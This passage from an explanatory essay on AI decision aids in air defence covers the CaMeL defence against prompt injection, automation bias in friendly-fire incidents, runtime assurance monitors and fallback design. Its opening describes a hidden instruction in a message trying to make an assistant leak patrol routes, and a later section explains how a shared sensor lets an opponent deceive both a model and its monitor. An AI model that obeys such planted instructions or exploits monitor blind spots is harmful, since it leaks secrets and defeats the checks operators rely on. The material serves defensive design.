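A design called CaMeL does this by dividing the work between two language models. The first, the planner, receives the operator's request but none of the untrusted text. The second, the reader, processes the untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the planner's instructions and checks each action.

Suppose the operator asks for a summary of the latest messages about an aircraft and wants it sent to the fighter controller.

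1. The planner writes a short program that finds the messages, passes them to the reader for a summary and sends the result to the fighter controller.
2. The reader summarises the messages. If one of them contains an instruction to send patrol routes to an outside address, the reader may be fooled, but it has no way to send anything or add a step to the program.
3. The software labels the summary as derived from outside messages. Before sending it, the software checks a rule, for example that such text may go only to people in the operations centre and that the recipient must come from the operator's request.

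The protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes improvements for business use, notes that the design also works when an organisation can't retrain a model or inspect its internals. Many air forces are in that position with a vendor's model.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* compares the design with sandboxing, which confines a program to an approved set of connections. If the sandbox allows email, a hidden instruction can still make the assistant leak secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL checks the source of the data in each message and the context in which the assistant is sending it, so it can block that email while allowing others.

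The guarantees are incomplete. The planner writes its program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises this choice because some features of Python make it hard to predict where information will flow. For example, an error can change which steps run next, and a hostile message might be able to trigger that error. Some research languages check the flow of information before a program runs, but fewer programmers know them.

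The design also makes the assistant less flexible, since the planner has to set out the steps before any messages are read. The planner can't plan properly for a request such as "do what the tanker crew asks in its next message", because the steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read. The software has to refuse the request or ask the operator to approve the new steps.

CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the reader's summary is accurate. A hidden instruction could make the reader omit a missile warning, and the summary would still go to the right person by an approved route. Designers can reduce this risk by having the reader fill in a form with fields for time, position and identity instead of writing freely. A hostile message could still change a value, but it could not insert a persuasive paragraph. The crew would lose any detail that the form has no field for.

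### Giving each part only the access it needs

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a system gets only the data and tools its job requires. A model that summarises public posts doesn't need signals intelligence, and an assistant that drafts courses of action doesn't need permission to change a track's identity. A component can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret and a way to send it out. Removing either one prevents that component from leaking it, even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes.

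In the ship case, separate readers could have handled the public and the secret information and passed findings to the analyst, each labelled by type of source. This separation would make it harder for an assistant to spot connections between the two, and finding those connections may be the main reason for giving it both. An air force could let an assistant combine the two for research and require a person to review the result before it enters the store or an official report.

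Some actions will still require the software to rely on untrusted text and have real authority, such as changing a track from hostile to friendly after an allied unit reports by message. The software can hold the change until a person approves it, and show the original message beside it. If approval requests are too frequent, automation bias may lead people to approve changes without checking them, so designers should reserve these requests for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

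## How operators rely on decision aids under pressure

An operator who must approve a recommendation can stop a bad one, but only by disagreeing with the aid at the right moment. Crews rely on the aid too much when they accept wrong advice or fail to act because it raised no alert, and too little when they reject correct advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of operators relying too little on a decision aid. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

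An opponent can exploit over-reliance by making the aid give a false recommendation that looks like its usual good ones. A long run of accurate advice helps the opponent, because crews learn to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An opponent could therefore leave an aid alone for months and trigger a false recommendation only on the day of an attack. It can also cause under-reliance by setting off false alarms until crews stop responding.

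### What a warning is worth

Suppose an aid watches 1,000 harmless tracks and 5 hostile ones. It warns about 99 percent of the hostile tracks and, wrongly, about 2 percent of the harmless ones. The share of its warnings that are right is

(5 × 0.99) / (5 × 0.99 + 1,000 × 0.02) = 4.95 / 24.95 = 20 percent

Four out of five warnings are false because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 200 to 1. If decoys or spoofed signals raise the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, the aid still catches as many hostile tracks, but only 5 percent of its warnings are correct.

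| | 2 percent false alarms | 10 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| False warnings | 20 | 100 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| Time to check them all, at one minute each | 25 minutes | 105 minutes |

If these tracks all arrive within an hour, one person can check only 60 of the 105 warnings. If the person picks those 60 at random, they would include about 2.8 of the 5 hostile tracks on average. The opponent would therefore keep about two attackers from being examined, even though the aid warned about them.

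A crew who dismiss every warning at this point will be right 95 percent of the time, so the habit is easy to acquire. But a track with a warning has a 1 in 21 chance of being hostile, compared with about 1 in 18,000 for a track without one, so a warning is a very good reason to examine the track more closely, even though it is a poor reason to fire.

A second, independent check can restore much of the lost value. Suppose a camera confirms 90 percent of the hostile tracks and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the harmless ones. Of the tracks with both a warning and a confirmation, 47 percent would be hostile. The camera would fail to confirm 10 percent of the hostile tracks, so the crew shouldn't assume that an unconfirmed track is harmless.

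### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Base rates also mattered for Patriot, the US Army's missile defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American units, nine of which were successful engagements of ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot's software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions) and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

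The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign. Two fatal misclassifications in 41,000 flights is an error rate of 0.005 percent, but those two made up 18 percent of the engagements. The error rate was presumably higher among flights that passed within range of a Patriot radar, but it could still have looked negligible in a test.

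The crews had little information to check the software's label against. The Board found that the coded radio system for identifying friendly aircraft (identification friend or foe, or IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own battalion headquarters. Hawley explains in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington research centre, that Patriot can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In Iraq the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

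Operational tests had already shown the Army that the software could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that this information never made it into operators' training or procedures, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. He describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied.

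Hawley, who assessed the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory, attributes them partly to automation bias. He traces that bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and he warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had taught them. Neither he nor the Board attributes the deaths to a learned model. The Board says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report is classified.

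The Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements. More control helps only if they have the skill and time to disagree with the software. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found in tests of three later software versions that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones when it fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed the other.

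According to Air Force Times's summary of the Navy's 152-page investigation, the Link 16 data network, through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night, and the ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. The ship's displays labelled both jets "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that an early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

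The watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF equipment was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). People on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

A short calculation shows how much that belief can matter. Suppose working equipment gets a reply from 95 percent of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. Silence then favours hostile by

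1 / 0.05 = 20 to 1

If a fault cuts the reply rate to 50 percent, a hostile aircraft is only twice as likely to be silent as a friendly one. With prior odds of 1 to 10 that the aircraft is hostile, an operator who knows about the fault should put the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile at 17 percent. An operator who doesn't know about the fault would reason soundly from the same display and put it at 67 percent.

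Investigators found that the crew also had "multiple data points" that should have indicated the aircraft were friendly, and they judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given everything available to him. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators blamed over-reliance on Gettysburg's technology and the crew's failure to notice red flags or raise concerns. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members pressing an objection. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous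 45 days. The two explanations are compatible, since people who rarely work together may find it harder to question a display that a senior officer trusts.

The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The published findings describe defective equipment and ordinary software faults and don't list AI as a cause. Because the Navy redacted much of the investigation, the public can't reconstruct exactly what the captain saw and when.

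### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Much less is known about the three American F-15Es shot down over Kuwait in the first days of the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that US Central Command first attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. Unnamed sources then told reporters that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles, but officials had not confirmed this when Ryan reported it in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

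In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed the Kuwaiti fighter as the cause, according to *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (Scanlon, 2026). The Service works from open sources and may be repeating the earlier press reports, so its listing adds little independent confirmation.

The pilot was under pressure because Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace and a drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. But the public accounts don't establish what his displays showed, what his controllers told him, or whether any decision aid was involved. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* says it is unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A former fighter pilot quoted there called the incident "perplexing", because a pilot on an air defence mission should query the other aircraft's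 transponder before firing. Until investigators publish their findings, the case is evidence that friendly fire remains a danger in crowded airspace, but it can't support any claim about automation bias.

### Experiments on aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft by their features and did five practice rounds. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers.

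Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study switched their answers 23 percent of the time. For AI advice, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI: it was 20 percent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. An introductory course could therefore make operators rely on an aid more before further training makes them rely on it less. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone.

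The suggestions were right or wrong at random, so on a question with two possible answers they were no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants didn't know this, and it was reasonable for them to follow an adviser described as well tested. The switching rate therefore measures how much the advice influenced people, not how often they trusted it unwisely.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

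Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common, and they knew more about AI. They also got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background and practice scores, but not for every other difference between cadets and civilian students. The experiment also didn't test either group under fatigue, enemy fire or responsibility for someone's life.

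Cadets appeared to reject correct advice in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. These rates look doubtful, and the real ones could be much lower. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, would receive about 524 pieces of AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count many trials in which cadets answered correctly, received advice that agreed, and kept their answer.

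### Do explanations improve accuracy or only agreement?

An explanation can make operators accept more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. To detect this, researchers have to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong recommendations.

Suppose an aid chooses between two labels and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, operators accept 90 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95 and 70 percent. The number of correct decisions is

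without explanations: 80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.50 = 82

with explanations: 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.30 = 82

With explanations, operators agree with the aid in 90 cases instead of 82, but their accuracy doesn't change. A survey would probably find that they liked the explanations. If an opponent then makes the aid wrong half the time, operators with explanations get 62.5 cases right and operators without them get 70. Explanations that don't affect accuracy in an ordinary trial can therefore reduce it under attack.

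These acceptance rates are invented, and neither aircraft experiment included explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti for the finding that designs work best against automation bias when they make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. They add that explanations that are simplistic or take too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. They give no effect sizes. The warning is plausible for air defence because a heat map or a model's written reasoning can easily accompany a wrong answer. An air force that buys an aid with explanations should test it with some deliberately wrong recommendations and compare the crews' accuracy with and without the explanations.

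### Design choices and the time they take

Operators could record their own judgement before they see the aid's. This should make it harder to adopt the aid's answer without thinking, but the aircraft experiments can't show by how much, because every participant answered first. It doesn't remove the problem, since the civilians still followed wrong advice about 18 percent of the time. Answering first may also make people defend their own answer when it is wrong.

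The experiments allowed 7 to 10 seconds for that first judgement. Making it for every track would take someone 23 to 33 minutes of each hour if the aid handles 200 tracks an hour. Making it only for the 25 warnings in the base-rate example would take three to four minutes, which a crew could probably spare. For 105 warnings, it would take 12 to 17 minutes.

A display can also put the evidence against a label next to the label. On Gettysburg, the most useful line might have been that IFF was unreliable, because it would have changed the meaning of every aircraft on the screen that didn't reply. The software should generate such a line from the equipment's fault reports, so that the next watch sees it too. If each line takes five seconds to read, 25 warnings take about two minutes and 105 take about nine. No experiment described here measured the benefit of showing this evidence. The display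 would become useless if it listed a minor objection to every label, so designers should include only evidence strong enough to change the decision.

There is some evidence on how people respond to stated uncertainty. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points. The cadets reacted more strongly. They switched 8.5 percent of the time after advice from a well-tested source, human or AI, and 4.6 percent after advice from one still in testing. Overall switching rates elsewhere in the paper are about twice as high, so the ratio between these two figures is more reliable than the figures themselves. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as good calibration. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an exaggerated test record would have influenced the cadets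 just as much.

A figure based on recent experience would be harder to exaggerate. Next to each new warning, an aid could display "5 of the last 25 warnings were hostile", which takes a second or two to read. During an attack with decoys, the figure would fall as crews identified the false alarms, and a sudden fall would be a sign of deception. The figure can't help with tracks that crews never identify.

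Limiting operators' workload may matter more than any of these displays. In the large survey, switching after AI advice was 3.5 points higher in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft or allowed less time. Those rounds always came last, so fatigue may account for some of the increase.

Two operators could check 105 warnings in about 53 minutes, but a stricter warning threshold can reduce the workload without adding people. Suppose it cuts false alarms from 10 to 4 percent but lowers detection from 99 to 90 percent. The aid then issues about 45 warnings, one person can check them all within the hour, and the crew examine 4.5 of the 5 hostile tracks instead of 2.8. When nobody is flooding the system with false alarms, however, the stricter threshold makes the crew miss more hostile tracks, so they should be able to change it.

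Practice without the aid should preserve the skills that Patriot officers lost, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In the large survey, people who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. But when Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, practice scores did not significantly predict who followed it. Skill at a task may make people rely less on the aid in general without making them better at spotting a particular error.

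Crews should therefore practice with aids that fail. The Defense Science Board, as quoted by Hawley, asked for Patriot training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". In a weekly one-hour session, a crew could spend part of the time identifying aircraft unaided and the rest using an aid that instructors have secretly given a wrong label or a dead IFF receiver. Instructors could record how often each crew accepted the false label, how often they rejected a true one, and how many seconds they took.

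## Limiting what the aid may do, and falling back when it fails

Even well-trained crews will sometimes accept a wrong recommendation. Designers can reduce the harm by limiting which actions the software can initiate and by preparing simpler methods for crews to use when it fails.

### Checking that a recovery is still possible

Runtime assurance places a simple, checked monitor between a complex system and the actions it proposes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a cycle that repeats many times a second in a fast aircraft:

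1. The complex system, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would lead.
3. The monitor checks whether a prepared recovery would still work from there.
4. If it would, the action goes ahead. If not, a backup controller starts the recovery.

The monitor has to check the recovery because an aircraft can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid breaking one. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft must stay 30 metres apart. At just over 30 metres they comply, but they may be closing so fast that no turn can keep them apart.

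Suppose a drone that can hover is flying toward a boundary at 20 metres a second and can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

speed² / (2 × braking) = 400 / 8 = 50 metres

When the drone is 60 metres from the boundary, its software proposes to hold its current speed for another second. This would leave only 40 metres, and the drone needs 50 to stop, so the monitor rejects the proposal. The backup brakes immediately and stops the drone 10 metres short of the boundary.

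Full braking is abrupt. Some monitors instead look for the safe command closest to the proposed one:

minimise (actual command − proposed command)², provided that a recovery stays possible

In the example, braking at 1.9 metres per second squared for that second would be enough, though the drone would then have to brake fully.

The monitor's check doesn't depend on how the complex system works, so engineers can retrain a network without verifying the monitor again. They also may not have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. In its case study, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally issued unsafe commands.

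A decision aid can use the same method for its recommendations. Suppose an aid recommends sending a fighter to inspect a track 20 minutes away. The fighter has 3,000 kilograms of fuel and burns 50 a minute, so it would arrive with 2,000. But the flight home takes 30 minutes and the fighter must land with 600 kilograms in reserve, so it would need 2,100 when it starts back. The monitor therefore blocks the recommendation.

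*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful step. When a proposal breaks a limit, the monitor sends the complex system a report of which limit was broken and requests a new proposal. The aid could then choose a fighter with more fuel or add a tanker. The backup takes over only if the new proposal fails too.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known example in fighters is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in September 2014. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, adding a safety margin. If the path would meet the ground, the software performs the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

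In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet (about 2,700 metres) in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system has a good record, although the reported totals differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots, and may be more recent. Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which use a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves,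 but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. That is the developer's own estimate, and the number of saves alone can't confirm it.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when waiting longer felt uncomfortable. Engineers concluded from this that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Pilots can still switch it off, or choose a smaller safety margin for low flying.

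Auto GCAS has an easier task than an air defence aid because the ground stays where the map shows it and the same recovery works in almost every dive. An aid that helps a crew decide whether to fire has no comparable map of who is hostile, and an opponent may be imitating an airliner.

### AI pilots inside fixed limits

The Air Force used a similar arrangement when it let AI fly a real fighter. In August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights (DARPA, 2023). Two years later, the Air Force and DARPA installed AI in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that test pilots use to try out flight control software.

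The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they added the AI. Test crews set further limits for the dogfights, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved.

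*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Kohler does not say how often the automatic system intervened. The tests are good evidence that a fixed monitor lets engineers change an unproven system quickly without much greater risk to the aircraft.

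They are not evidence that the AI would choose the right target, because an aircraft can stay inside all 200 limits while attacking friendly forces. The X-62A also had a pilot on board whose job was to watch one aircraft, whereas an air defence crew may have to watch 200 tracks.

### Proving a property before use

Formal verification is a way to try to prove that software has a stated property for every input in a given range. If the property doesn't hold, the method should find an input that violates it. Researchers have often studied formal verification using ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They compressed the system's large table of advice into small neural networks.

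One natural property is that a collision-avoidance network never advises a turn toward the intruding aircraft. Sotoudeh and Thakur used an exact method to show that one such network violates this property.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, approaches such questions as a search. Engineers ask it for an input that breaks the property, and if the search shows that none exists, the property is proved. Suppose a tiny network should advise a turn whenever an intruder is within 10 kilometres. It does so when this score is positive, where d is the distance in kilometres:

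score = max(0, d − 5.4) + max(0, 5.6 − d) − 0.3

Each max either returns zero or passes its value on, which gives four combinations. Both can't be zero at once, because d would have to be below 5.4 and above 5.6. In each of the other three, the score is a straight line, so its lowest value is easy to find. Below 5.4 kilometres the score is 5.3 − d, which turns negative once d passes 5.3. It stays negative until 5.7, so the network fails to advise a turn between those distances, even though it would pass a test at every whole kilometre. If the constant were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the score would never fall below 0.1, and the property would hold at every distance.

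Each additional max can double the number of combinations. A network with 300 maxes can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex splits a max into its two cases only when it has to. Even so, Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formal verification still takes a lot of computation and does not scale to the large networks in modern autonomous vehicles.

Designers could still use it on a small network that turns a few numbers, such as range and speed, into a piece of advice. It is poorly suited to recognising a missile launcher in an image, both because the network is too large and because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a launcher. A proof also covers only what the network does with its inputs. If an opponent has forged the intruding aircraft's position, the network will give advice that is provably correct for the forged position, not the real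 one.

### Written rules acting on learned labels

Some designs use a network to recognise objects and written rules to decide what may follow. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, write the general form as

output = g( f(inputs), z )

where f is the learned network, z is an explicit rule or fact, and g combines the two. They expect such systems to be easier to interpret and more adaptable than networks alone, but their paper is a survey of possibilities.

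A lawyer or a pilot can read a rule such as "no engagement inside a civil corridor without a second identification" and object to it. Testers can check every case, since an aircraft is either inside or outside the corridor and has zero, one or at least two identifications. An engineer can change the rule in an afternoon without retraining any model.

But the rule relies on the position and identifications that the earlier stages supply. If false position reports move an airliner's track out of the corridor, the rule no longer protects the airliner. A false broadcast counted twice could also pass for two identifications.

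A clear rule can fail badly when its inputs are false, as an F-35 accident in Alaska showed. According to the summary of the investigation in MyBaseGuide's *military aircraft accidents*, ice had formed inside the landing gear, and all the valid sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The flight software switched to its rules for an aircraft on the ground, and the F-35 became uncontrollable in the air. The pilot ejected safely. No learned model or opponent was involved, and comparing the sensors would not have helped, because they agreed.

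Designers can make a rule more cautious by having it account for uncertainty in its inputs. If a track appears 2 kilometres outside the corridor but its position could be off by 3, the rule should treat it as inside. This protects more airliners, but it also gives an attacker a wider strip in which the defender will hesitate. The attacker can widen the strip further by jamming the radar to make positions less certain.

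Rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might cross into a forbidden area to avoid hitting the ground. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) warns that an air defence aid could choose the wrong action and let a threat through when another aid disagrees with it. Designers need to rank the rules beforehand, since a crew has little time to do it during an attack.

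### When the monitor trusts the same sensor

A monitor has to be separate from the system it watches. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, explains that a small monitor can serve as the trusted part of a system if engineers isolate it and let it veto the main controller. The Boeing 777 runs a complex controller beside a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. In a decision aid, isolation means the model can't change the monitor's code, limits or memory. Similarly, a language model that reads hostile text should have no access to the tools that act on it.

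Even when a monitor's software is isolated from the model's, an opponent can deceive both through a shared sensor. Suppose the model and monitor each miss 1 percent of dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But if both rely on one radar, and an opponent's trick deceives that radar 30 percent of the time, both will miss at least 30 percent of the situations in which the opponent uses the trick.

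Formal proofs can hide this weakness. Engineers often prove a large system safe one part at a time, using the guarantee about one part's output as an assumption about the next part's input. Hobbs and colleagues describe this method for a collision-avoidance system. The first assumption has to be about the sensors, and an opponent may be able to make it false. The rest of the proof would still be correct, but it would no longer apply to the system.

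Bansal and colleagues show how easy it is to overlook a shared sensor. They work out when engineers could safely relax the rule in safety standards that forbids a monitor from using a learned model's outputs. One case is an output that doesn't depend on the function being monitored. For example, a car's obstacle monitor could use lane markings found by a network, because the network finds lanes and obstacles separately. But they acknowledge that both functions can use the same sensor data. Their reasoning works for a fault in one of the programs, but an adversary who deceives the camera could cause a fault in both.

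The remedy is to give the monitor at least one input that the model doesn't rely on, ideally one that is hard to forge. A monitor that checks for a radar echo before accepting a broadcast position would catch a false aircraft that exists only on the radio, but it would be little help in identifying a real one. The obstacle monitor in Bansal and colleagues' earlier design uses laser measurements, and a geometric formula gives the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. That monitor detects obstacles but doesn't identify them. No comparable formula separates a hostile aircraft from a friendly one, so for the decision that matters most, an airspace monitor has to rely on coded replies, flight plans and people.

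### Who may act, and how quickly

The limits on an aid should depend on how much harm a wrong action would do and how long the crew can afford to wait. A commander can compare the two risks:

chance of a wrong action × its harm < chance that waiting loses the target × the harm that follows

If this holds, there is a case for letting software act before a person approves. Suppose shooting down an airliner counts as 200 units of harm and a hit on the base as 10. If there is a 1 percent chance that the target is an airliner, acting at once carries an expected harm of 2 units. If waiting for approval creates a 10 percent chance of a hit on the base, the expected harm of waiting is 1 unit, and a person should decide. If that chance is 80 percent, the expected harm of waiting rises to 8 units, which supports letting the software act.

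Deception can reverse the answer about whether the software or a person should decide. If false identifications raise the chance of hitting an airliner to 5 percent, the expected loss from acting at once is 10 units, and a person should decide even though the delay will probably let an attack hit. The software can't make this correction if it relies on an error rate from peacetime tests.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) modelled air defence decisions by how much time an incoming threat leaves to respond. People decided in the low-stress scenario, AI assisted them in two moderate-stress scenarios, and the high-stress scenario was fully automated. Full automation makes sense when a missile will arrive before a person can decide. But if authority depends only on the time available, an opponent can remove people from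 the decision by sending many fast targets at once.

Authority should therefore also depend on what the action could destroy. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Action | Minutes available | Seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder tracks on the screen | Software acts | Software acts |
| Send fighters to look | A person approves | Software alerts the pilots, and a person can cancel |
| Fire at an object confirmed as a missile | A person approves | Software may fire within limits set beforehand |
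| Fire at an object that may carry people | A person approves after a second identification | No shot without a person's approval |

Under the last row, the defender will sometimes take a hit that automatic fire would have prevented. The rule also gives an opponent a reason to make missiles resemble aircraft. Commanders may accept these risks because the opposite policy would let an opponent use a false label to get airline passengers killed. The second-to-last row still depends on how the aid confirms that an object is a missile. Given the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a software label should not count as confirmation without separate evidence, such as a speed no crewed aircraft can reach.

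Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) argue in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* that a command system built mainly to respond faster can become fragile, because it may fail to recognise an unexpected event and still recommend actions rapidly. They do not test this experimentally, and their argument is stronger for decisions about starting or widening a war than for decisions about a missile ten seconds from a ship. One remedy they propose is redundancy, which for a crew means having more than one way to do each essential job.

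### Falling back in order

An opponent who can't deceive an aid may be able to cut its connection. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. He finds that authority, testing and training have not kept up with the technology, and recommends making clear who holds authority over an AI system throughout its life.

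Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order, so that a simpler version of the aid still works after each failure. Without such a plan, losing a data link can leave a crew with a screen that looks normal but no longer updates.

| What has failed | What the crew still has | What the aid may do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All sensors, links and models | Identify, rank and recommend |
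| The learned model | The air picture and written rules | Rank by position, speed and coded replies |
| The data link | The site's own sensors | Recommend action only on tracks those sensors can see |
| The tracking software | Radar returns and voice radio | Nothing, and the crew follow practised procedures |

The aid should be allowed to do less when it has less evidence. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of its last reported position after a minute without updates. The corridor rule should allow for all of that distance, which will block many engagements. The display should also show how old each track is, so that the crew don't aim at a place the aircraft has left.

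Falling back works only if the software detects the failure. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that look for missing "heartbeat" signals, which each component sends at regular intervals, and for values outside a reasonable range. These checks detect a receiver that has stopped working more easily than one that is reporting false data. The crew also need to know each time the system steps down to a more limited mode, and so do crews who come on watch later, as the USS Gettysburg case showed.

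Designers then have to choose when the aid should return to normal. If it returns as soon as the link recovers, an opponent can make it switch back and forth by jamming in short bursts. If it waits for two minutes of steady signal, a one-second burst every two minutes can keep it in fallback. Letting a person end the fallback early avoids both problems, provided that person can check the data independently.

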